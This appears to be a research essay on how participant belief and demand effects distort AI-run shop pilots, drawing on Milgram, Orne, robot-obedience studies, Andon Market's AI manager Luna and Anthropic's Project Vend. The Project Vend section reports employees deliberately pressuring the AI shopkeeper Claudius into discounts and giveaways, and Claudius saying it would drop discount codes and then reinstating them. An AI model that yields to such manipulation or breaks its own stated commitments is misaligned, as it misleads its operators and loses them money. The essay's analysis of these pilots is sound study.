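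Better numbers came from Milgram's own archive. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, who had compared what participants said they believed with the shocks they gave. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than people who didn't. If belief were unrelated to behaviour and each version were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about 1% of the time. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires, that 56% of the participants had defied the experimenter at some point, and that believers were two and a half times more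 likely to defy him.

Other researchers read the same answers differently. Milgram replied to the critics that 80.1% of participants had said the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. Niemi, Machery and Doris write in *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* (Scientific American) that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. Both sides can find support in the table that Milgram printed in his 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*.

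| What the participant said about the shocks | Defied the experimenter | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fully believed they were real | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Had doubts, but thought they were probably real | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| Wasn't sure | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Thought they were probably not real | 7.6% | 16.2% |
| Was certain they were not real | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The top two rows together include 85% of the defiant participants and 74% of the obedient ones, which one could call similar. The top row alone shows a gap of almost 15 percentage points. The table also implies that about 63% of full believers defied the experimenter, compared with about 48% of everyone else. "Two and a half times more likely" therefore makes the difference sound larger than it was, and the figure is probably an odds ratio.

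The table also implies that about 37% of the people who said they fully believed in the shocks obeyed to the end. Unless many of them misreported their beliefs, disbelief can't explain all of the obedience. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue that disbelief also can't easily explain how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and the many replications. They make a good case against the claim that nearly everybody saw through the deception. Their argument that people wouldn't have been upset if they knew the shocks were fake is weaker, because Holland's forewarned participants looked upset too.

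A pilot will probably include a similar mixture of staff who believe in the AI's authority and staff who doubt it, and the two groups' behaviour may differ moderately. Researchers could at least estimate the difference with 656 people, but in a shop as small as Andon Market, the investigator has to understand each worker individually.

### Why later reports of belief are weak evidence

The dispute over whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real has lasted decades, partly because their answers depended on when and how they were asked. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, describes a study by Hollander and Turowetz of 91 interviews recorded immediately after the experiment. Of the 46 obedient participants, 72% said at least once that the learner hadn't really been harmed. One of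 them told the experimenter, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." Yet in the questionnaires that Milgram mailed later, 74% of obedient participants said the shocks had been real or probably real.

The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, since the samples differ and a shock can hurt without doing harm. But they leave very different impressions of what the same kind of person was thinking. Both sets of answers also have problems. Somebody who has just given a screaming man 450 volts has a strong motive to say he thought it was harmless, and in the interviews he was talking to the person who had told him to do it. By the time the questionnaires arrived, participants had heard more about the purpose of the research. They could see themselves as having helped with important science, and they would have contributed little if they had seen through the trick.

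Participants had also heard different things straight after the session. Russell reports that the first 600 or so left the laboratory thinking they had given real shocks, because Milgram's staff told them the machine's labels applied to small animals. Milgram wanted to stop word from spreading around the city that the shocks were fake.

Orne described a further problem, which he called the "pact of ignorance". A participant who has seen through a deception suspects that admitting it will spoil his data. The experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either, so he asks something like "You didn't realise, did you?", the participant says no, and the experimenter doesn't ask further. An operator who has spent $100,000 on a shop and a worker who likes his job have even stronger reasons to make this pact.

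Workers' behaviour may also affect what they later believe. A worker who ignored Luna's instructions for a month may decide afterwards that she was never really in charge, because that belief makes his behaviour look reasonable. An investigator would then find that sceptical workers ignored Luna more, even if scepticism had not influenced them at the time.

News can also change how people remember their earlier beliefs. A worker who read Andon Labs' account of the August dismissal before an interview in September would find it hard to recall how much power he thought Luna had in June.

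Behaviour recorded at the time avoids some of these problems. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (2026) reports that participants who eventually quit broke the experiment's procedure in 30.6% of the sequences they completed, significantly less often than those who went to the end. The obedient participants' most common violation was reading out the memory questions over the learner's screams. They may not have taken the memory study seriously, or they may have wanted to get an awful task over with. In a shop, similar evidence would include whom a worker phones when something goes wrong, and whether he checks Luna's orders with a human before acting on them. Such records still need interpreting, but nobody can revise them later.

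### The size of demand effects

Economists can estimate demand effects without asking participants what they believed, by encouraging some to respond one way and others the opposite way, then measuring how much their responses change. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, gave about 19,000 online participants standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they would be doing the researchers a favour by giving more than they normally would, and told others the same about giving less. They gave other groups a weaker hint, saying only that they expected people who saw these instructions to give more, or to give less.

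Call the average behaviour after the upward push *y*⁺ and after the downward push *y*⁻. The quantity of interest is *y*⁰, how people would behave if they were not trying to please or thwart the researcher. Suppose that the deliberate pushes are at least as strong as any cues already present, and that people move, if at all, in the direction of the push. Then

*y*⁻ ≤ *y*⁰ ≤ *y*⁺.

The same idea works for comparing two arrangements, A and B. The true difference must lie between *y*⁻(A) − *y*⁺(B) and *y*⁺(A) − *y*⁻(B), the cases where demand distorts the results for A and B in opposite directions.

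Suppose an AI-run shop puts up a card telling visitors that the shop expects them to ask for more discounts than usual, and 30% of them ask. On other days the card tells them the shop expects fewer requests, and 18% ask. A similar shop with a human manager tries the same cards and gets 16% and 10%. Without demand effects, the share of visitors asking for a discount would be between 2 and 20 percentage points higher in the AI-run shop. The range is wide, but it excludes zero, so eagerness to play along can't fully explain why people haggle more with the AI.

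In the study, average behaviour differed by about 0.13 standard deviations between the two weak hints (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). That is equivalent to moving an average person from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The explicit requests for a favour produced a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move that person to the 73rd. The paper argued that ordinary experiments contain nothing as blunt as these requests, and concluded that typical demand effects are modest.

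Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less. They repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some participants what the researchers expected to find didn't change the results, and even offering them money to answer in line with the hypothesis didn't consistently get them to do so.

A meta-analysis by Nicholas Coles and colleagues combined about forty studies that varied what participants heard about the hypothesis. On average, participants' responses shifted towards the hypothesis by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but the effects ranged from very large shifts towards it to substantial shifts away from it. The shifts away conflict with the bounding method's assumption that people don't react against a push. Orne had also noticed that participants who become fully aware of what the experimenter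 wants sometimes overcorrect in trying to be honest.

### From short online tasks to months of work

Most participants in these online studies spent a few minutes on a task for people they would never meet. A shop worker may spend months in a pilot and know the operator's staff by name. Orne expected people who put more time and effort into a study to care more about its outcome, so demand effects could be larger in a pilot than online.

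There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Orne and Holland suggested asking a secretary to type a letter perfectly, tear it up and type it again. They predicted that after two or three rounds the employer would need a new secretary, although the same woman would probably do it without complaint in an experiment. People will put up with more in an experiment that lasts an afternoon than in a job. After several weeks, a worker may be focused on filling shelves and getting home, and stop thinking about what Andon Labs wants to find.

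The famous evidence on people at work comes from the Hawthorne factory near Chicago, where researchers varied the lighting in the 1920s. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the lights were dimmed, because the workers knew they were being studied. Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered the original data and found that this pattern didn't exist. The researchers had changed the lights on Sundays, and output was higher on Mondays whether or not the lights had changed. They also found hints of a subtler effect, since output responded more to changes in artificial light than in daylight. Hawthorne therefore gives little reason to think that workers in a pilot will work much harder because someone is watching, though it doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

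A bigger limitation is that the online studies measure only how people react to what they believe a researcher hopes to find. A worker who relaxes because his pay is safe is responding to his contract, not trying to please anyone, and the figure of 0.13 standard deviations doesn't measure how strong that response will be. The online results give an operator a reason not to worry too much about workers who want to be helpful, but they don't justify dismissing the effect of a backstop. To judge that effect, the operator needs to know whether the workers believe the backstop exists and what they think it covers.

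### Asking workers, customers and suppliers

Orne recommended starting with a very general question about what the study is for, and asking about specifics much later. If someone says "I don't know", the interviewer should encourage a guess, because most people have a definite theory. In a pilot, the first question has to be even more general, because asking a customer what the experiment is about would reveal that there is one.

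| Group | When to ask | First question |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Before the first shift, after about two weeks, soon after any visible human intervention, and when they leave | If a friend asked how this shop is run, what would you say? |
| Customers | On the way out, choosing people at random | As far as you know, who runs this shop? |
| Suppliers | After their final order, or after a few orders picked at random | Who were you dealing with at the shop? |

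Questioning suppliers takes particular care, because a single odd question could tip off a supplier who has never heard of Andon Labs. Wizard-of-Oz researchers face the same risk when they ask participants whether they suspected a hidden human.

Repeated interviews can also plant ideas in workers' heads. Orne suggested stopping different participants at different points and never questioning the same person in depth twice. A shop with three employees can't do this, but it can keep the early interviews to two or three open questions and save detailed questions for the day a worker leaves.

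The interviewer should come from outside the operator and should not know how the worker has behaved. Workers are more likely to be honest if they know nothing they say will reach their employer under their name. Telling them at the start that no answer can spoil the results also removes one reason for the pact of ignorance.

A questionnaire for a worker leaving Andon Market might read as follows:

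1. If a friend asked how this shop is run, what would you say?
2. Who decides what happens here? Please give some recent examples.
3. Think of the last time Luna told you to do something you thought was a mistake. What did you do? What did you expect to happen if you ignored it?
4. Suppose Luna spent $2,000 on stock that nobody wanted. What would happen next, and who would lose the money?
5. Suppose Luna decided that someone should lose their job. How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that they would actually lose it?
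6. Of the next 20 orders that Luna places, how many will a person look at first? How many will a person cancel?
7. If the shop lost money for six months, what would happen to the staff's pay?
8. Why do you think the company runs the shop this way? What result does it want, and what result would you like?
9. When did you start to think these things, and what gave you the idea? Did you ever think differently?

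The sequence matters because question 6 implies that people might be checking Luna's orders. A worker who had never thought of this could answer questions 2 and 4 differently after hearing it. Questions 5 to 7 ask for numbers or concrete predictions, which are easier to compare across workers than answers to "Did you believe Luna was in charge?" The investigator can also check the answer to question 6 against the intervention log. A worker who expects people to cancel 10 of the next 20 orders, when they usually cancel one, greatly overestimates how often people overrule Luna.

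A customer might answer only the first question in the table and then say who they think would pay if the shop gave away too many discounts. For a supplier, the useful follow-up is to ask who he thinks would pay the bill if the shop closed.

### Using quasi-controls

People can't always say what they noticed, so Orne added *quasi-controls*, participants who try to work out, or act out, what a study seems to call for. He counted a careful interview after the experiment as one form. In another, the *non-experiment*, people from the same population see the equipment and hear the instructions but don't go through the procedure. They then say or show how they would have behaved if they had. He also used *simulators*, who pretend to have had a treatment they didn't get, in front of an experimenter who doesn't know who is pretending.

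One of Orne's studies shows how this can catch a mistake. He and Evans staged a power failure, during which the experimenter hurried out of the room, to see what hypnotised people do when the hypnotist leaves unexpectedly. Five of the six hypnotised people came round only gradually. Only one of the six said afterwards that he had suspected a trick, so interviews with that group alone would have made the staging look successful. But five of the six simulators kept pretending for the full half hour because they guessed someone was still watching. The overhead lights had stayed on, one of the recording machines had kept running, and there was an obvious one-way mirror in the wall.

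The researchers fixed these details and tried again. This time five of the six simulators stopped pretending as soon as the experimenter left, while the hypnotised group behaved much as before. They could take the hypnotised group's behaviour at face value only after this second attempt.

An operator could cheaply run a non-experiment before opening a shop. The operator would show a dozen experienced shop workers from the same city the employment contract, the handbook and a few of the AI manager's messages, then ask each what they would do if the manager ordered something absurd or told them to work a late shift. If they all say they'd ring the operator, the paperwork alone makes the backstop obvious, and the operator can rewrite the paperwork to match the target deployment before anyone starts work.

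Simulators, who only pretend to believe, would help test whether an observer can recognise belief from behaviour. The operator could tell a few temporary staff, truthfully, that a human will reverse any bad decision, and ask them to act as if the AI had the final word. A shift supervisor who doesn't know about this instruction would then guess which workers really believe in the AI's authority. If she can't tell, the regular staff's obedience is not evidence that they believe in it.

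Orne stressed that quasi-controls can't prove that demand characteristics caused a result. If the recruits predict exactly what the pilot's staff later do, the staff may have been acting out the same expectations, or the recruits may know how shop workers behave. A mismatch can be more informative. If the recruits all say they would ignore the AI manager, but the staff follow its rota for six months, the staff are probably doing more than acting out what the situation seemed to call for.

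## How workers behave under an AI boss they do not think is in charge

A worker who thinks Luna can't really sack him might start coming in late, ring Andon Labs whenever Luna is difficult, or fix Luna's mistakes himself because that's quicker than arguing. Lateness makes Luna look like a worse manager than it is, while fixing its mistakes makes it look like a better one. So an investigator who finds that the staff doubt Luna's authority still doesn't know whether the shop's results overstate or understate Luna's ability as a manager.

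### Less effort

People turn up on time partly because they could lose their job if they don't. Suppose losing his job would cost a worker $3,000, and he thinks each late morning raises his chance of being fired by one percentage point. Being late then costs him $30 on average. An extra half-hour in bed is worth $15 to him, so he gets up. If he comes to believe the operator would overrule two out of every three dismissals, the average cost of being late falls to $10, and he stays in bed. The shop opens late and takes in less money, and the agent looks worse than it would if its threats were credible.

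*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment that varied how closely an employer checked call-centre staff for cheating. A significant fraction cheated more when the checks became laxer, as they would if they were weighing the gain against the risk of being caught. But a substantial proportion didn't respond, and the difference was related to how well people thought the employer treated them. Workers might therefore slack off less under a pleasant AI manager than its lack of power would suggest.

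The worker who lost their job at Andon Market in August 2026 had arrived late, and Barmann's summary of Andon Labs' own post describes other incidents too. The worker asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to the store, and Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

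The worker seems to have expected no consequences, although this account comes from the employer that dismissed them. They may have thought that Andon Labs would overrule Luna, or may simply have noticed that Luna let most things pass.

An investigator needs to know whether workers withheld effort because Luna was lenient or because they expected a human to overrule it. Petersson believes a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", The Star reported. If Luna's leniency was the cause, it would presumably be just as lenient in a shop with no human above it, so the lost effort is a real effect of putting Luna in charge and belongs in the result. If workers expected a human to overrule Luna, the lost effort biases the result unless the target deployment has a similar backstop.

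Guaranteed pay protects a worker when the shop loses money, but not when he loses his job. It therefore weakens his reason to care whether the shop survives, but does not change the threat of dismissal.

### Appeals and quiet repairs

Workers can also bypass the agent. Luna wrote in its April post that it asks "the Board" about broken tools and strategic uncertainties, so any employee who read the post knew that someone else could resolve problems. If a barista reports a broken milk fridge to the operator instead of the agent, and the operator has it fixed by noon, the café has a normal day. The agent gets the credit for the repair unless someone logs the call.

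If this becomes a habit, though, it can make the agent's later decisions worse. The agent never learns that the fridge is unreliable, so it keeps ordering too much milk. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the operator now has the information and therefore the real authority. The first month's accounts might overstate how well the agent performed, and in the third month its judgement might look worse than it is because it lacks that information.

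Some workers fix an AI manager's mistake without telling the agent or the operator. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, drawing on a report in Der Spiegel, gives an example from Andon Market. Luna told the staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to pick up the telephone and ask it what things cost. The staff put prices on the goods anyway to keep the shop running, although Luna still set the prices.

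The missing price tags may not have been Luna's mistake. In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders acknowledged that they had left the tags off themselves because they wanted customers to interact with Luna. If so, the staff were fixing a problem the founders had created on purpose. Without that fix, the shop would have sold less, and a reader would have blamed Luna for a rule no ordinary retailer would impose.

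Employees also correct human managers' mistakes, so not every correction is a sign of staged authority. Extra corrections would bias the result if workers made them because they didn't take the agent seriously. A shop assistant who thinks his AI boss has the final word may hesitate to put price tags on the stock against its instructions, but he'll do it without much thought if he sees the boss as a gadget his employer is testing.

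### Extra cooperation and performing for reporters

Workers who see their job as an experiment may go along with strange orders, as Orne's participants did, which would make Luna look good at getting people to do things. Their cooperation helps the shop when Luna makes a sensible request, such as asking someone to stay late for a delivery, but a refusal would have been more useful when it asked for 999 toilet seat covers on the shop floor.

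Workers may also adjust what they say for reporters. Journalists from at least six outlets have visited Andon Market and its few employees. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool for the company behind it. An employee who agrees might reasonably see interviews as part of the job, and might give a cheerful account to a local television crew and a funnier one to a more sarcastic outlet. These answers have little effect on the shop's takings, but they can change what the public thinks Luna is like as a boss.

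| What workers do | Effect on the business | How the agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| Make less effort because they don't expect punishment | Worse | Less competent than it is |
| Take problems to the operator | Better at first, but the agent learns less | More competent at first, possibly less competent later |
| Repair its mistakes quietly | Better | More competent than it is |
| Cooperate more because it's an experiment | Better if the orders are sensible, worse if they're silly | Better at leading people, and either better or worse at business |
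| Perform for reporters | Small | Either, depending on the reporter |

All five can happen in one shop, or even in one person. A worker might arrive late, put up the missing price tags, and tell a reporter that his boss is lovely. The newspaper would print the compliment, and the shop's profit would show only the combined effect of the lateness and the price tags.

### What the staff have said

The best-known testimony comes from the shop's original part-timer, who spoke to Pirate Wires in August 2026, days after news of the dismissal. "It's the easiest job I've ever had," he said, and he described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more concerned that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably.

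This sounds like a man whose boss has no authority, but the job may also have been easy because there was little to do. Schäfer reports that the shop had sold about 800 products after roughly four months, which at 56 opening hours a week is just under one an hour. In a shop that quiet, the job could have been very easy even under a strict human manager with full power to fire people.

He wanted the shop to do better financially even though his wages didn't depend on it, which also counts against the idea that guaranteed pay simply makes staff indifferent. But the lead attendant had told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales, so wanting a profit may not have meant working for one.

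Luna appears more involved in earlier testimony. In April, an employee with long retail experience told a reporter that Luna checked in with him frequently over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and used a kind tone. He called its choice of stock "very all over the place". The Star reported that he earned $24 an hour without health benefits and that his two colleagues earned $22. Those wages were above the city's minimum, so all three had some reason to keep the job whoever was in charge.

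Another employee told Sources that her phone interview had gone smoothly, but she found it jarring that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end. By September, an employee was telling Der Spiegel that Luna came across as a real and notably friendly boss. He also complained that it had failed to get a permit for the awning and the shop sign, which he said a human would have dealt with long ago. He was surprised that Luna had made room for people, with local artists and traders selling tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop. He sent interested sellers to Luna, which negotiated the terms, so he deserves some credit for this part of the shop, which seems to work.

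The later description of a "real" superior doesn't fit a decline from a boss who checks in often to one who hardly exists, though the novelty of messages from an AI may have worn off by August. The accounts also differ in that the August employee spoke anonymously, which makes frankness easier. With so few people on the payroll, several of the quotations may come from the same person.

None of the accounts directly addresses whether the speaker expected Andon Labs to overrule Luna. "Non-entity" could mean that Luna rarely gave orders, that it gave orders nobody had to follow, or that it was bad at its job. A retailer would need to respond differently to each. For example, it could prompt an AI to give more orders if it gave too few, but that wouldn't help if staff ignored the AI.

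### The doctors and the mugs

A failed sale in June 2026 suggests that Luna, the AI manager, mattered in practice. John Torous and Jill Noorily, doctors who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty had no authority to take cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo. The Next Web reports that the doctors then spent about two weeks emailing Luna. Its payment links failed, its instructions contradicted each other, and it sometimes didn't reply. The mugs were broken when they finally arrived.

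The employee could presumably have taken cash, written down the sale, and sorted it out later, as many shop assistants would if the till broke down. One would also expect somebody who thought his boss didn't matter to fix the problem quietly like this. The staff left another problem unfixed in April, when Luna mismanaged the rota so badly that the shop closed for three days.

There are several possible explanations for the lost sale:

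- The employee accepted that only Luna could authorise a payment.
- He was following Andon Labs, which according to Sources made customers pay through Luna by choice, so that they would experience checking out with an AI.
- He didn't want to spoil the experiment by stepping in.
- He would be paid the same whether or not the doctors got their mugs.

The incident would be strong evidence of Luna's authority only if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, the operator had the authority and Luna was just part of its checkout procedure. The last two explanations depend on the shop being a pilot, so an ordinary shop with the same software might well have made the sale.

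Even if these doctors had been a random sample of customers who arrived while Luna was offline, one refusal out of one attempt would give a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100% for how often staff refuse. They weren't a random sample, because The Next Web would have had less reason to repeat the story if the employee had taken the cash. The August quotation has the same problem, since a striking remark like "the easiest job I've ever had" is more likely to be quoted than "it's fine".

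The two anecdotes show that at least one employee felt little supervision from Luna and that at least one sale failed because Luna was absent, but they don't show how common either is. They don't contradict each other, because a boss can give few orders and still be the only one who can complete a sale.

### Obeying robots and AI supervisors

Experiments can give every participant the same instructions and change only who gives them. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew to thousands. Either a man in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot gave the instructions and urged people to continue when they wanted to stop. Participants knew they could leave. After 80 minutes, 12 of the 14 people instructed by the man (86%) were still obeying, compared with 6 of the 13 instructed by the robot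 (46%).

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. Geiskkovitch, Cormier and colleagues developed the work in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (2016).

Later studies in Poland found smaller differences. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, used a version of Milgram's procedure in which participants pressed up to ten switches to give another person increasingly strong shocks. About 90% pressed all ten, whether a robot or a human gave the orders. Because so many people obeyed in both groups, the study had little room to detect a difference.

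Maj, Grzyb and colleagues returned to tedious file-renaming in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025). This time 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. The people under the robot also worked more slowly and renamed fewer files. This may be the more useful finding for managers, because a worker can follow every order at half speed, and a count of refusals would not show it.

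All of these robots had human authority behind them. A university had put the robot in the room, and in the 2013 study a hidden person controlled it, so that was also a Wizard-of-Oz study. Some participants may have obeyed because they wanted to help the researchers. Others may have stopped because they thought a robot had no authority to insist. The studies didn't separate these motives, so the gap between 46% and 86% could reflect a reaction to taking orders from a machine, doubts about the machine's power, or both.

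*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants. People consistently complied less with unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI. The pattern held in the last experiment, where participants had money at stake. Responses varied with age and with people's tendency to comply without dissent.

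This resistance would probably improve a pilot's results, because workers would stop some of the agent's worst orders before they did damage. It would also carry over to an ordinary AI-run shop to the extent that it comes from knowing the boss is an AI. But unethical orders are unusual, and workers who refuse to cheat a customer for an AI may still be willing to do routine work for it, such as stacking shelves.

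### AI feedback and AI interviews

Most of what an AI manager sends its staff is closer to the feedback studied in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) than to tedious or immoral instructions. That field experiment, at a financial technology company in Asia, separated who produced the feedback on employees' work from who the employees thought had produced it.

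The AI's feedback raised performance by about 13% compared with feedback from human managers (the *deployment effect*). Telling employees that the feedback came from an AI lowered performance by about 5% (the *disclosure effect*), and the harm was smaller among those who had been with the company longer.

Everyone on the staff at Andon Market knows that Luna is an AI, so a pilot like this measures the effect of the AI's advice together with the effect of disclosing its source. The company's experiment suggests that good advice can help more than disclosure hurts. But an operator shouldn't hide the AI to avoid the disclosure effect, because staff in the target deployment will usually know about it too.

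The experiment provides little evidence about how workers behave under an AI they think is powerless. People who want to improve can use feedback even if its source can't punish anybody. But a worker told to work on Sunday may gain nothing by obeying except staying out of trouble.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a natural field experiment on about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines, who had a great deal to gain. A recruitment company randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and made every hiring decision, including those for applicants the AI had interviewed.

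Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. These are relative increases, so the 12% means the share who got an offer rose from about 8.7% to 9.7%. About 5% of applicants in AI interviews ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, but 78% of those who had the choice picked the AI.

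This is good evidence that people don't automatically stop trying when they deal with an AI that lacks the final say. An applicant who believed the AI had no power still had good reason to answer well, because a human would judge the answers.

Andon Labs gave its staff much less incentive of this kind, since nobody seems to have promised them that a person would read their exchanges with Luna and reward the helpful ones. A chain could make that promise, and might then find that human oversight makes its workers more cooperative with the AI. But the interviews lasted minutes and the applicants wanted the job, so the interviews can't show how an employee behaves in the fourth month.

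### Where employers enforce the AI's directions

In some ordinary workplaces, people already expect to follow software. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. Five of them (two crew members at chains, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst) had a system that directed work or made recommendations that their organisation expected people to follow.

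One crew member described the scheduling system as "like a new manager" and said someone came in once a week to check that staff were following it. The recruiting director could disagree with the system, but then had to justify the decision to the team, which wasn't necessary when following the AI.

In these workplaces, supervisors add to the AI's authority by telling workers off for ignoring it, whereas at Andon Market engineers may reduce it by cancelling the AI's worst ideas. Workers at either place could truthfully say that humans oversee the AI. A pilot that concludes only that "the staff knew humans were in charge" therefore leaves out the most important detail, which is whether those humans would back the AI or the staff.

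Enforcement didn't produce complete obedience either. The other crew member said that after a reprimand, staff would follow the system for a while and then go back to doing what they preferred. The supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output caused problems for everybody else. So if staff in a pilot gradually stop following an AI manager's instructions, the backstop isn't necessarily the cause. Some of this would probably happen even in a chain with a weekly inspection.

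Workers had also lost people they could go to. The crew member who described the drift missed the contact with managers and coworkers that the system had replaced. Lee and colleagues argue that staff need ways to discuss and challenge an AI's repeated decisions. A pilot with an attentive operator may be more pleasant in this respect than the target deployment. A worker who can message an engineer about an unfair rota may put up with an AI manager that he would resent if nobody answered.

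The finance workers were in a similar position to the employee who couldn't sell the mugs. Software approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain its decisions to customers without knowing the reasons. One banker pointed out that customers asked her, not the system, why it had turned them down. An employee in this position can look unhelpful or incompetent because of someone else's decision, so visitors who complain about a pilot's staff may be objecting to something its agent or operator decided.

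Five interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and the researchers recorded what people said but didn't measure how much work they did. Most of the systems also had a narrower role than Luna, which chats with its staff and chooses the stock. The study is still a useful corrective to the pilots, because the participants were ordinary employees who had used the systems for at least three months and whose employers expected them to keep doing so.

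### Whether the AI's decisions bind

None of the AI or robot experiments above varied whether the machine's decisions were binding. Most compared a machine with a human. The question for a pilot is how workers treat the same machine when they think its decisions are final, compared with when they think someone will step in.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it can stand in for |
|---|---|---|
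| Cormier and colleagues; the two Polish studies | Whether a robot or a human gave the orders | Reactions to a machine that gives orders on behalf of an institution |
| Lanz and colleagues | Whether an AI or a human gave an unethical instruction | Workers' willingness to block an agent's harmful orders |
| Tong and colleagues | Who produced the feedback, and who employees thought had produced it | The separate effects of an AI's advice and of knowing that it comes from an AI |
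| Jabarian and Henkel | Whether an AI or a human asked the questions, with a human always deciding | Behaviour towards an AI with no final say, when people want something from the human who has it |
| Nagin and colleagues | How closely an employer checked for cheating | The loss of effort when workers expect to get away with more |

Adding the drop in obedience from the robot studies to the extra cheating from the call centre may not give the total effect of an AI boss without power. People may obey a robot less because they doubt its power, in which case the sum would count that doubt twice. The two effects could also interact. For example, staff might not mind that a human boss they like is weak, but ignore a weak AI boss completely.

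A direct test would give two groups of shops the same agent, wages and handbook. The operator would review every decision about staff before it took effect in one group, and commit in advance to letting all lawful decisions stand in the other. Staff in both groups would be told the truth about their own arrangement, so the test would need no deception. The researchers would compare lateness, ignored instructions, unprompted repairs and calls to the operator. If staff were late just as often in both groups, the lateness at Andon Market would look much more like a response to Luna's leniency than to the humans behind Luna.

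## How customers behave when the shopkeeper is a known experiment

Staff rarely gain much from an AI manager's mistakes, but customers can get a free drink and have no job to lose. In the 2025 office pilots, people who knew the shop was an experiment tried hard to trick the agent, which probably made it look worse than it would have with ordinary shoppers. When Andon Labs opened shops to the public in 2026, some people visited because they were curious about the experiment, which probably made business look better for a while.

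### Project Vend, phase one

In spring 2025, Claudius's shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged Claudius on Slack to ask for products, report problems or haggle. Claudius was supposed to make a profit.

Anthropic reported that employees "immediately tried to get [Claudius] to misbehave". Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and refused to explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing bargains. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some products, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

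As a joke, one employee asked Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others started to order "specialty metal items". Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold them at a loss. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of the cubes.

Other mistakes had less to do with pressure from customers. Someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told people to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

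| What went wrong | What customers contributed | Would it happen with ordinary customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Discount codes and giveaways | They kept asking | Probably less often |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | They started a craze as a joke | Yes, with any unusual order |
| No sale of the $15 six-pack for $100 | One of them made an absurdly generous offer | The offer would be rare, but the agent might miss smaller opportunities too |
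| $3 Coke Zero beside free Coke Zero | Nothing, and one of them pointed it out | Yes, wherever the same product is cheaper nearby |
| Payments to a non-existent account | Nothing | Yes |

Only the discounts and giveaways depended mainly on who the customers were. Anthropic noted that its employees are "not entirely typical customers", which is a reason to give less weight to that part of the result, but Claudius would have run the shop poorly with other customers too.

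The employees also gave Claudius business advice, which shoppers rarely give a shop. One suggested taking pre-orders for specialised items, and Claudius turned the idea into a service called "Custom Concierge". Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A better agent could have profited from this advice, and its results would then have overstated how well it could do alone.

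### Phase two and its many changes

The shop did much better later in 2025. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, but it had changed many things along the way:

- Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Claudius got software for keeping track of customers, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.
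- It could take payment before it ordered something.
- Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise.
- The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London.

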